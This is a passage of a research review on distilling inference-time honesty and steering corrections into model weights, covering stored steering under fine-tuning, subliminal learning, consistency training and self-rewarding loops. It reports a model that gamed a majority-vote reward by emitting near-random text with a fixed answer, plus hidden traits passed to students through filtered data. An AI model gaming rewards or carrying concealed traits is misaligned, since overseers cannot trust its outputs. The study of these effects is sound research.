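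These are first-order approximations, which ignore terms that grow with the square of the change. Doubling a shift roughly quadruples the error. Adila and colleagues say that the equivalence is local and may fail when changes are large. ITI moves each selected head by fifteen standard deviations, so nobody should assume that the approximation holds there. (Storing the shift in a bias avoids the problem because it involves no approximation.)

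Steering and weight changes can also differ because a layer adds the MLP's output to its input. Changing the MLP's last matrix alters only the MLP's output, while steering after the addition acts on the sum. Adila and colleagues trained small steering modules at that point in every layer and came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average across six reasoning and question-answering tests. This is good evidence that trained steering can do much of what fine-tuning does. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning can do much of what steering does, which distilling a correction requires, and none of the tests measured honesty.

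Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, convert weight changes into steering vectors. They trained LoRA adapters for three writing styles, such as answering everything in bullet points. They calculated how fast the activations change as an adapter's strength rises from zero, and averaged this rate over many prompts to get a vector. Their bound on the approximation error again grows with the square of the strength, and averaging over prompts adds further error. Steering a single layer with these vectors produced the intended styles 46.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method they tested. Combining the adapters directly, in all layers, achieved 79.9%. Some of that difference must come from using one layer instead of all of them, so the gap doesn't measure how much the conversion lost.

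### What later fine-tuning does to a stored correction

Further training can still alter a correction stored in the weights. Developers and users routinely fine-tune released models, usually without intending to undo earlier changes.

Glass and colleagues tested what such training does to stored steering, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit amplified a direction associated with short answers, and another weakened or removed a direction so that the models refused fewer requests. They then trained all of each edited model's weights with either supervised fine-tuning on about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers.

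Their measure of behaviour, preservation, is calculated like retention, with the fine-tuned model in place of the student. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 169.8 tokens before the brevity edit, 85.1 after it, and 70.2 after supervised fine-tuning. Preservation is (169.8 − 70.2) / (169.8 − 85.1), or 1.18, which is above 1 because the answers became even shorter after fine-tuning.

| Model | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, RLHF | Reduced refusal, supervised | Reduced refusal, RLHF |
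|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.18 | 1.09 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.22 | 1.02 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.03 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.98 |

After supervised fine-tuning, three models kept the whole brevity effect, SOLAR lost all of it, and Qwen lost most of it, so the mean of 0.73 describes none of them well. Qwen's figure is also sensitive to small changes, because its answers were already short and the edit had removed only about 14 tokens.

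Glass and colleagues attribute the weaker result for reduced refusal to the training data. They estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples, or some 260, contain refusals, while few examples work directly against brevity. If they are right, a few hundred contrary examples were enough to undo two thirds of the refusal edit's effect. But they didn't vary the number of these examples, so the explanation is plausible but rests on only two cases.

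The difference between the supervised fine-tuning and RLHF results is even harder to interpret. The two methods used different data, and Glass and colleagues warn against treating the results as a comparison of methods. The RLHF runs also had a tenth of the learning rate and fewer than half as many training steps, so they may have preserved the edits simply by changing the models less.

As a control, the researchers gave some of the same training to unedited models. Supervised fine-tuning raised their average refusal rate only from 0.90 to 0.94, so the large rebound in the edited models was a real loss of the edit's effect. SOLAR is a partial exception because its unedited copy rose from 0.60 to 0.79, while its edited copy ended at 0.62. The edit therefore still had some effect, even though preservation is slightly below zero.

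The control also lowers the estimate of how much of the brevity edit's effect survived RLHF. RLHF alone shortened the unsteered models' answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 95.9, and the edited models averaged 59.4 tokens after the same training. The edit made answers 47.1 tokens shorter before RLHF and 36.5 tokens shorter afterwards, so about 77% of its effect survived, less than the preservation of 1.03 suggests. Glass and colleagues report no matching control for brevity under supervised fine-tuning, so training on OpenOrca may account for some of the short answers there.

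Random variation probably doesn't explain the main results. When the researchers repeated one RLHF condition five times, refusal rates ranged only from 0.13 to 0.16.

### How behaviour can revert while the edit stays

Fine-tuning might have removed the behaviour by reversing the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices write along the steering direction d. Their vector recovery ratio is

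(‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖),

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. It is 0 if the strength along d stays where the edit left it, and 1 if it returns to its original value. The average over all twenty runs was 0.004, or 0.4%, and no run reached 2%. For reduced refusal after supervised fine-tuning, the ratio averaged only 1%, although 69% of the behavioural effect had disappeared.

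A ratio based on lengths could miss changes in which inputs produce an output along d, so the researchers also calculated how much of the edit the training update cancelled. It cancelled 0.09% on average and never more than 0.79%. Training changed the weights along d about 2.9 times as much as along an average random direction, but those changes were almost at right angles to the ones that would have restored the original weights.

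The behaviour can return even if fine-tuning leaves the edited matrix unchanged. Suppose a matrix outputs (2, 4) for one kind of request and (0, 0) for every other kind, and a later layer triggers some behaviour whenever the first number exceeds 1. An edit that sets the first number to 0 changes (2, 4) to (0, 4) and stops the behaviour. Fine-tuning can bring it back by making the later layer respond to the second number, which still distinguishes the two kinds of request. Vector recovery is then 0 because the edited matrix hasn't changed, but preservation is also 0 because the behaviour has returned.

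It is unknown whether the real models did something like this. Glass and colleagues measured only the types of matrix that contained the edits and didn't trace which other parts of the model took over. They suspect the original direction no longer controls the recovered behaviour, in which case steering along it again wouldn't help, but they didn't steer the fine-tuned models to test this.

An intact edit in the weights is therefore no evidence that the correction still works, so anyone who fine-tunes an edited model has to measure its behaviour again. Glass and colleagues prefer live steering to a stored edit where possible, because a developer can recompute the vector after each round of training.

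Glass and colleagues didn't test honesty. If pressure from later training data determines whether a correction lasts, ordinary datasets in which almost every question gets a confident answer could weaken a correction that makes a model say "I don't know". The study also didn't compare stored steering with the same behaviour acquired through training, so its results don't show whether a distilled correction would last longer.

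## Does a student trained on corrected outputs keep the correction?

In the closest experiments so far, students usually kept much of the improvement that a correction gave the teacher, and some outperformed the teacher. But those experiments concern mathematics, prompts and sycophancy. No published study appears to have trained a student on the outputs of ITI or DoLa and measured how much of the correction the student kept.

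Distilling ITI or DoLa would save little time at inference. A developer can store ITI in the weights as a bias without any training, and Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa lengthens decoding by only 1% to 8%. DoLa may also not improve chat models, which would leave no gain to distill. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven versions of DoLa on instruction-tuned models, which scored between 58% and 60%, compared with about 61% for ordinary decoding.

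### Three kinds of training target

The simplest target is the corrected model's text. The student learns it by supervised fine-tuning, which minimises

L_text = −(1/N) Σ log p_S(y_t | s_t),

where s_t is the question plus everything written before token t, y_t is the token that the corrected model wrote there, p_S is the student's probability and N is the number of tokens.

A developer who can run the corrected model can also record its probabilities p_T for every possible next token. The student then minimises

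L_prob = (1/N) Σ KL( p_T(· | s_t) ‖ p_S(· | s_t) ).

In on-policy training the student writes the text, mistakes included, and the corrected model supplies only the probabilities. One version of the loss is

L_on = average over y from p_S of (1/|y|) Σ KL( p_S(· | s_t) ‖ p_T(· | s_t) ).

L_on also swaps the two distributions inside the KL divergence. With the teacher's distribution first, the loss heavily penalises the student for giving too little probability to any token that is likely under the teacher. Putting the student's first mainly penalises it for favouring tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The order doesn't matter if the student can match the teacher exactly. If it can't, and the teacher splits its probability between answering and abstaining, putting the student's distribution first may lead the student to learn only one of the two.

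Averaged over many draws from the teacher, L_text equals L_prob plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. Training on text therefore has the same objective as training on probabilities, but with sampling noise, because each answer contains only the tokens the teacher happened to draw.

### How well does text transmit a steering vector?

Training a student on the teacher's text can take far more data than training it on the teacher's probabilities, because text is a noisier target. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared the two targets on identical text in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. A steering vector gave the teacher a preference for one animal, and the steered teacher then wrote only number sequences. The student was the same frozen model with one trainable vector added in the same layers, so the two vectors could be compared directly. Training on probabilities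 recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while training on text still fell well short after tens of thousands.

Their explanation starts from how strongly each direction in activation space affects the probabilities on the training text. Call this strength λ. If the student trains on probabilities with step size η, then after k steps it has recovered a share

1 − (1 − ηλ)^k

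of the teacher's vector along that direction. With ηλ = 0.1, a hundred steps recover nearly all of it, and with ηλ = 0.001 they recover about 10%. More steps solve the problem for probabilities. For text they also amplify the sampling noise, and under the same approximation the final error along a direction has a variance of about 1/(λN). A direction with a hundredth of the influence therefore needs a hundred times as many tokens for the same precision.

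For an honesty correction, this suggests training on questions where the correction changes the answer, because λ is larger there. New prompts may not be necessary, since Chen and colleagues found that sampling more completions from the same prompts worked as well as adding prompts. However, their student could represent the correction exactly, which made its task easy.

Ordinary students have no such slot for a vector, but they can still learn one from text. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher the prompt "You love cats", had it write number sequences, and removed any that referred to the trait. They then used LoRA to fine-tune a copy of the unprompted model on 10,000 samples. The student came to prefer cats, and its activations shifted in nearly the same direction as the prompt had shifted the teacher's. Undoing the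 student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the preference.

When the researchers steered the teacher directly, students learned the steering vector every time, even when it was random. But the behaviour transferred only if the vector also produced it during live steering. Transfer was weaker and less consistent when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the teacher and student being the same model, because different models represent a concept along different directions.

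A student may learn more than a steering vector captures. In a counting experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026), a steering vector tuned directly for the task matched a trained student on familiar inputs. But on counts from 11 to 15, which were missing from the teacher's training data, the student scored 11.1% and the steering vector scored 0.0%.

These results weaken the case for filtering a steered teacher's text. A developer can delete every evasive answer, but if the vector that makes the teacher honest also makes it evasive, the student may still learn evasiveness from the remaining answers. Nobody has tested this for honesty vectors.

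Steering strength also affects how useful the text is. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered models towards unfaithful, toxic, hallucinated and sycophantic answers, then used the text to train detectors for those behaviours. Stronger steering made the answers less varied. Only 41 of 136 steering set-ups produced a better detector than prompted text, and the best ones balanced the strength of the behaviour against coherence and diversity. A student that learns to write from steered text could suffer more than a detector, because it also copies the repetitive wording.

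### Students of prompted models

A prompt that makes answers more truthful is also an inference-time correction, and there is better evidence on retention for prompts than for steering. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, gave the teacher a system prompt, withheld it from the student, and trained with L_on. One prompt was for medical multiple-choice questions and the other for judging whether a statement is harmful. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, later used the same code and datasets with prompts optimised for each model. The accuracies in the two papers give these retention figures:

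| Model and task | Ye and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 2.18 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 2.41 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 2.56 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness | 1.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmfulness | 1.35 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness | 2.50 | 0.73 |

Ye and colleagues' students seem to have gained about twice as much as their teachers did from the prompt. On the medical questions, much of the difference between the columns comes from the prompts. The Llama-3.1-8B students reached almost the same accuracy in both studies (76.7% and 77.1%), but the prompt added only 3.8 points in one study and 13.4 in the other. Retention is the student's gain divided by the prompt's gain, so when the prompt adds little, any benefit from practising on the task pushes retention above 1.

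Ye and colleagues' choice of checkpoint may also have raised their students' scores, because in the mathematics and game experiments they reported whichever checkpoint scored highest on the test. Wang and colleagues averaged the last three checkpoints, so their figures are more reliable, although they trained each student only once.

In five of Ye and colleagues' six comparisons, on-policy training did better than training on the teacher's text and probabilities. It also did less damage elsewhere. After they distilled the harmfulness prompt, the on-policy student was about 4 points more accurate on the medical questions than the student trained on the teacher's text. Freezing the teacher made a bigger difference than training on-policy. On the puzzle game Sokoban, the student won 53.9% of games with a frozen teacher, but 18.8% when it was its own teacher and so the teacher changed with every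 update.

A student trained to internalize a prompt can do worse when given that prompt again. Wang and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B student answered 74.8% of the medical questions correctly without the prompt and 65.3% with it. Adding the prompt turned 15.7% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Training had not constrained how the student behaves with the prompt present, and adding a penalty for answering differently with and without it cut the 15.7% to 1.6%. Steering could have the same problem. If a developer leaves the steering vector on as a safeguard after distillation, it might apply the correction a second time, so the developer would have to test the combination.

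### Training against sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's stated view even when it is wrong, is closer to honesty. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a simple correction, removing the user's opinion from the prompt. The model first answers the question without the opinion. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to give the same answer when the user adds something like "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong.

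The training targets can be false. If the model answers the clean question wrongly, consistency training teaches it to repeat the mistake whatever the user prefers. The method therefore suits honesty better than truthfulness. The MASK benchmark treats a model's answer without pressure as its belief, and consistency training rewards giving that answer under pressure.

The researchers trained the models on several question sets and tested them on another, MMLU. The next table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion and its accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions.

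| Model | Avoids sycophancy, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

Every model improved, and general knowledge hardly changed. For Gemma 2 2B there is also a score for a live correction. When the researchers replaced the activations on the opinionated prompt with those from the clean prompt, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time. The trained student therefore kept about 35% of that improvement, (61.7 − 48.9) / (86 − 48.9). This is only a rough estimate of retention because the student learned from the clean prompt's answers, not from the model with replaced activations. (Training on the activations themselves gave a similar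 result.)

The study also shows why the answers should come from the model being trained. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo reduced its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic.

### Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation

The experiment that comes closest to distilling a steering correction through its probabilities is the one by Lu and colleagues, although it concerns mathematical reasoning. For their main model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the method works as follows:

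1. Sample four solutions to each of 512 problems. Separate the solutions that are correct and no longer than 8,192 tokens from all the rest, including correct ones that ran longer.
2. Scale every activation to length 1 and average within each group. The difference between the averages, again scaled to length 1, is the steering vector d.
3. Choose a layer and a strength α. Take solutions to 256 other problems that were wrong or too long, cut them off partway, and let the model continue with and without steering. The best setting raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer from 26.6% to 66.0%.
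4. Freeze a copy of the base model as the teacher. At every token, replace its activation h with h + α‖h‖d, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α is 0.3.
5. Let the unsteered student write a solution, and train it to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

The loss at each token is

Σ min( p_T(v) log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) ), τ ),

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. Without the minimum this would be the KL divergence with the teacher first. The cap τ = 0.06 stops any single vocabulary entry from dominating.

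The cap can backfire when one word matters most. Suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, while the student gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The term for "Canberra" is 0.39, well above the cap, so it counts as a constant 0.06 and no longer affects training. The term for "Sydney" is −0.21, and training can lower it only by making "Sydney" more likely, which would move the student away from the teacher. The cap evidently works for long mathematical solutions, but an honesty correction often depends on a single word, so a developer should check the cap before copying it.

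The next table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions. The steered column gives the teacher's accuracy when it writes its own solutions with the vector on throughout.

| Model | Base | Steered | Student | Fine-tuned on reference solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 25.6% | 71.9% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4% | 13.8% | 44.0% | 40.3% |
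| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1% | 62.2% | 66.3% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3% | 62.1% | 68.0% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 65.3% | 61.0% |

All five students beat their base models with steering switched off. The competitions have only 30 problems each, so the main model's 4.3-point gain is about five problems out of 120. But a gain on every model is unlikely to be luck. Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions lowered accuracy on four of the five models, though by only 0.1 points on one.

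The students can't have retained the teacher's improvement, because the teacher had almost no improvement to pass on. The retention figures, −0.10 for the first model and 30 for the last, are therefore meaningless. Steering made the main model far worse at writing whole solutions, even though it helped the same model finish partial ones.

Lu and colleagues don't explain this contrast, but their vector separates short correct solutions from long or wrong ones, so it may partly push the model to finish. That would help a solution already well under way and ruin one that has barely begun. During distillation the student writes the solution, so the teacher can't cut it short. A vector built only from shorter and longer correct solutions also improved the student, which fits this explanation.

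A vector that isolated correctness did less well. The researchers matched 221 wrong solutions with correct ones of similar length, and the resulting vector helped the student at first but later left it performing worse than the base model. This is discouraging because honesty vectors usually come from the same kind of contrast, between true and false answers. The evidence is weak, though, since the researchers tested the vector on only one model and only in mathematics.

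The vector's direction mattered. Random, shuffled and reversed vectors of the same strength all reduced the student's accuracy as training went on, so on-policy practice alone can't explain the gains. A vector built from only 64 solutions to 16 problems still brought the student's accuracy to 70.8%.

Before distilling, a developer should check a steered model's own answers if the student will train on its text. Those answers are a poor guide to whether the model's probabilities will help a student that writes its own text. In this experiment, they would have led a developer to reject a useful teacher.

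The teacher's probabilities also changed how the student expresses doubt. Where the student was weighing its uncertainty, they made words such as "probably" and "perhaps" less likely and "wait" and "actually" more likely. That may be good for solving problems, but losing the hedges could be a serious fault in a student meant to be candid about what it doesn't know.

### Correcting the probabilities directly

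A developer can also build the target by adjusting the teacher's probabilities and leaving its activations alone. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OGLS-SD*, start from the student's own attempts at a mathematics problem, sorted into right and wrong. They show the teacher each attempt in turn and record its logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The corrected logits are

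z = z₀ + λ(z₊ − z₋),

where z₊ is the average after seeing correct solutions, z₋ is the average after seeing wrong ones, z₀ is the teacher's starting point, and λ sets the strength. Seeing any solution changes how the teacher writes, and the subtraction is meant to cancel that change while keeping whatever distinguishes right from wrong.

Across five mathematics tests, the student's average rose from 58.1% to 64.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 74.9% to 78.3% for Qwen3-4B. Students trained by an uncorrected teacher that saw a reference solution averaged 62.1% and 76.3%. Fine-tuning on expert solutions again lowered accuracy, to 57.5% and 71.6%.

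Much of the improvement came from the subtraction. On one test, the smaller model's student scored 61.7% with it and 55.4% when the researchers amplified only the effect of correct solutions. They give no score for the corrected teacher's own answers, so we can't calculate how much of the correction the student kept. The same method could plausibly be used to distill DoLa, which also contrasts two sets of predictions, if someone finds a chat model that DoLa improves.

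### Why true answers can teach a student to guess

Suppose a developer asks the teacher for the birthdays of 365 obscure people, shows it each correct date, and trains the student on its answers. Every answer is true and confidently states a date. The student knows none of these people, so it can't learn which date goes with a new name, but it can learn to always answer such questions with a date and never with "I don't know".

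Yang and colleagues draw on earlier work to state the general result. If the teacher sees a reference answer r that the student can't see, the best the student can do is match the teacher's average over all the answers that might apply:

p*(v | s_t) = average over r of p_T(v | r, s_t).

For an unfamiliar birthday, that average spreads the probability over many dates. It assigns none to abstention because the teacher never abstained for any r. The student therefore guesses a date even when it has matched its targets as well as it can.

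Gekhman and colleagues found a related effect in 2024. Their models were slow to learn fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to them, and once they had learned those examples, they gave more wrong answers about facts they already knew.

More recently, Yang and colleagues found a similar loss of caution in reasoning. When they showed a teacher the correct solution, it gave lower probabilities to phrases such as "wait" and "hold on", which often come before a model checks its work. Students of such teachers used these phrases less often. A GPT-5.5 judge also rated their reasoning as overconfident more often than the reasoning of students trained on the contrasted logits.

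This risk is greater for some corrections than for others. Steering supplies no facts, so a steered answer usually draws on something the model already represents, though ITI also produced new errors. Consistency training uses answers the model gives unprompted. Selecting among samples is riskier because, if a model produces the right date once in a thousand attempts and an outside scorer picks it out, the student trains on an answer its teacher reached by luck.

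*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that successful distillation of reasoning doesn't show that the student can still tell which problems it can solve. To protect this ability, a developer can sample the uncorrected model several times on each training question. If the model never answers a question correctly, "I don't know" is a safer training target than the correct answer. The test set then needs to include questions the student can't answer, because a student that has learned to guess will score no worse on the questions it can answer.

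## What happens when correction and training are repeated?

Once a student has learned from a corrected model, a developer can apply the correction to the student, collect new outputs and train again. Repetition helps if each round removes errors that the previous round missed. If the step that selects the outputs keeps making the same mistakes, later rounds can undo some of the first round's gain. The evidence on repetition comes from work on mathematics, training for factual accuracy, and models that reward their own answers, and none of it involves distilling ITI or DoLa.

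### Expert iteration

Each round of this loop, expert iteration, has four steps:

1. Give the current model extra help, such as steering, a search procedure or many attempts at each question.
2. Score the results and keep the best ones.
3. Train the model to produce the kept results without the help.
4. Return to step 1 with the trained model.

Thomas Anthony and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 for the board game Hex. A neural network suggested moves, and a tree search used the network to look ahead and find better ones. They then trained the network to predict the search's choices, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

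STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to reasoning in language models. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and STaR kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model failed, STaR gave it the right answer as a hint and had it try again. ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues, 2023) dropped the hints and kept the sampled solutions that passed a check. Both methods restarted each round of training from the original model, which limits drift. Even so, on programming problems, most of ReST-EM's gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse.

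In games and mathematics, the check is independent of the model. The rules of Hex determine who won, and a reference answer determines whether a solution reaches the right number. A model that becomes confidently wrong still fails the check, though faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number passes. Checking a solution is also often much easier than producing one, as Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues note in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025).

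There is usually no independent way to check whether a model is being honest. A reference work can establish whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, but not whether the model believed it, or whether "I don't know" was an honest answer. The check has to come instead from a probe, a second model or the model's own judgement, and any of these may be biased toward the same falsehoods as the model being trained.

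### How a filter's errors build up

Suppose a model answers truthfully 60% of the time, and a filter accepts 90% of true answers and 25% of false ones. Out of 100 answers, the filter accepts 54 true ones and 10 false ones. If the student copies that mix exactly, it will answer truthfully about 84% of the time (54/64).

The result of the second round depends on whether the filter's errors are random. If they are, the filter again accepts 90% of the true answers and 25% of the false ones, and the student's accuracy rises to about 95%. If the filter instead always accepts the same quarter of false answers, perhaps because they sound authoritative, those are the only false answers left after the first round, and all of them pass again. The filter still rejects a tenth of the true answers, so the student's accuracy falls slightly.

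| Round | Random errors | Same falsehoods always pass |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 95% | 83% |
| 3 | 99% | 81% |

In the middle column, each round multiplies the ratio of true to false answers by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. In the last column, only the first round does this. Every later round multiplies the ratio by 0.9, so by the fourteenth round the model would be less truthful than at the start.

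The decline assumes that the filter rejects a new random tenth of the true answers each round. If it always rejects the same tenth, the student stays at 84% from the first round on. The assumption that the student copies the accepted mix matters more. If the filter rejects every answer to some question, that question drops out of the training set, and the calculation doesn't cover how the student will answer it.

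Measurements of real training show a similar contrast between random and systematic errors. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared how a model's weights change under correct and faulty labels. Flipping each label at random with probability ε multiplies the expected change by 1 − 2ε, so error rates of up to 30% made the change smaller but left its direction intact. Flipping the same share of labels by a shared rule, which selected the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, destroyed the direction. A truthfulness filter that mistakes a confident tone for accuracy would make systematic errors of this kind.

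### When the model supplies its own reward

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems without reference answers. The model answered each problem 32 times, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. With two of the three training sets, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the base model's accuracy on separate competition problems.

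With the third training set, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always match the majority. Training for longer on one of the other sets produced a similar collapse. Stopping early avoids the problem, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known answers.

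*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the same fragility in smaller models. Majority-vote training harmed Llama-3.2-3B's performance on mathematics and Qwen2.5-1.5B's on science. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialises in mathematics, stayed stable. That model collapsed after about 200 steps when it was rewarded for its own certainty instead.

A majority vote can be wrong by bad luck, because the sample happened to contain too many wrong answers, or because the model's favourite answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the case with two possible answers. If a single answer is right with probability ρ, the chance that a vote over m samples misses the model's favourite is at most

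exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

Bad luck therefore disappears quickly as m grows. A wrong favourite doesn't, and taking more samples makes the vote more reliably wrong:

| Chance that one answer is right | Vote of 3 is right | Vote of 15 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 79% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 21% | 2% |

Their training method makes smaller updates where the vote is close, which addresses only the cases where a wrong answer wins by chance. If the model's most common answer is itself wrong, the error is generally impossible to detect without outside information, because a nearly unanimous vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that training on this reward pushes the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, even if that answer is false.

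This makes it puzzling that majority-vote training works at all. Wilson and colleagues argue that it works because each update combines many problems, so errors specific to one problem push the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. A problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, yet they estimate that the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

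That explanation gives reason to doubt that the method would improve truthfulness. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail where errors are shared, such as with widely held misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, if a model usually answers that walking under a ladder brings bad luck, a majority vote will reward that answer, and other superstitions in the same batch will reinforce the model's habit of repeating them. The method's success in mathematics is therefore not evidence that it would work for truthfulness.

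Newer methods discard uncertain votes or intervene when correct answers start to disappear from the samples. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that the reward in these methods still comes from the model's own answers.

### Preference pairs for factual accuracy

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used a related score in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*. The model wrote several biographies of the same person, and another language model split them into claims and turned each claim into a question, such as "What year was she born?" The first model answered each question many times. A claim scored highly if the answers mostly agreed, and the biography with the higher average score became the chosen answer in a DPO pair. A second version checked the claims against Wikipedia. Both versions reduced factual errors in biographies and in answers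 to medical questions.

The version without Wikipedia has the same weakness as a majority vote, because a misconception scores as well as a fact if the model repeats it consistently. A lie detector used to label the pairs would share this weakness if it kept passing the same falsehoods. Averaging over claims also favours a biography with two safe claims over one with nineteen true claims and one error, so repeated rounds could make answers shorter and vaguer.

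Two successors from 2024 changed the source of the training signal. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* asked the model directly whether its answers were true and trained it on the resulting preferences. *FLAME* found that ordinary instruction training can itself make a model less factual, partly because human-written answers contain facts that are new to the model. For factual questions, it used the model's own answers as training examples instead of human-written ones.

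### Losing expressions of doubt

Repeated self-distillation can also remove signs of uncertainty. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 100 hard mathematics problems, with and without the full solution. Without the solution, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" about 183 times. When given the solution, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used such words 9 times.

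They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and to 20.2% after training on the answers written with the solution in view. The answers in the second set were also much shorter, so the larger drop can't be attributed entirely to the missing expressions of doubt.

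Two other experiments isolate them better. When Kim and colleagues penalised ten such words during reinforcement learning, accuracy fell, but by less than under self-distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned five models on their own correct solutions, written with expressions of doubt suppressed. All five got worse, and the strongest went from solving 24 problems (80.0%) to 13 (43.3%) on the same competition.

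Repeating correction and training amplifies the effect. Kim and colleagues normally kept the teacher frozen. When they let it slowly follow the student, solutions became even shorter and accuracy fell further. They interpret this as a feedback loop: a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher.

Self-distillation doesn't always reduce accuracy. In chemistry, where the questions were of only six types, it shortened the answers and improved accuracy. Results also vary within mathematics. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, on-policy self-distillation cut the DeepSeek model's AIME accuracy by about 40%. When Lu and colleagues tested a similar method, OPSD (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), on the same model, the model's AIME accuracy rose from 52.5% to 56.4%. The two experiments used different training problems and different losses, and it isn't clear which difference mattered.

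A model that writes "wait" less often while reasoning may still be candid about its final answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by having models state their confidence as a number. On-policy self-distillation raised average confidence in all eight comparisons. For example, Qwen3-8B's confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97%, while its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%. By the paper's own numbers, accuracy rose more than confidence in every comparison, so the gap between them narrowed, although the paper describes the result as worsening overconfidence.

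Their evidence is stronger on whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. On a tool-use task, Qwen3-8B originally gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in about 40% of pairs, with ties counting as failures. After self-distillation, that fell to under 9%, because its confidence was almost always close to 100%. Olmo-3-7B improved on the same measure and task, so this loss isn't universal either.

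Zhang and colleagues fix the problem by replacing the teacher's stated confidence in the training target with the student's own success rate, which they measure by letting the student attempt each question several times. On the tool-use task, Qwen3-8B's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 percentage points after ordinary self-distillation. The new target brought confidence to 0.7 points below accuracy without lowering accuracy. In a repeated loop, the developer would have to measure the success rate again each round because the student's abilities change.

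### Forgetting between rounds

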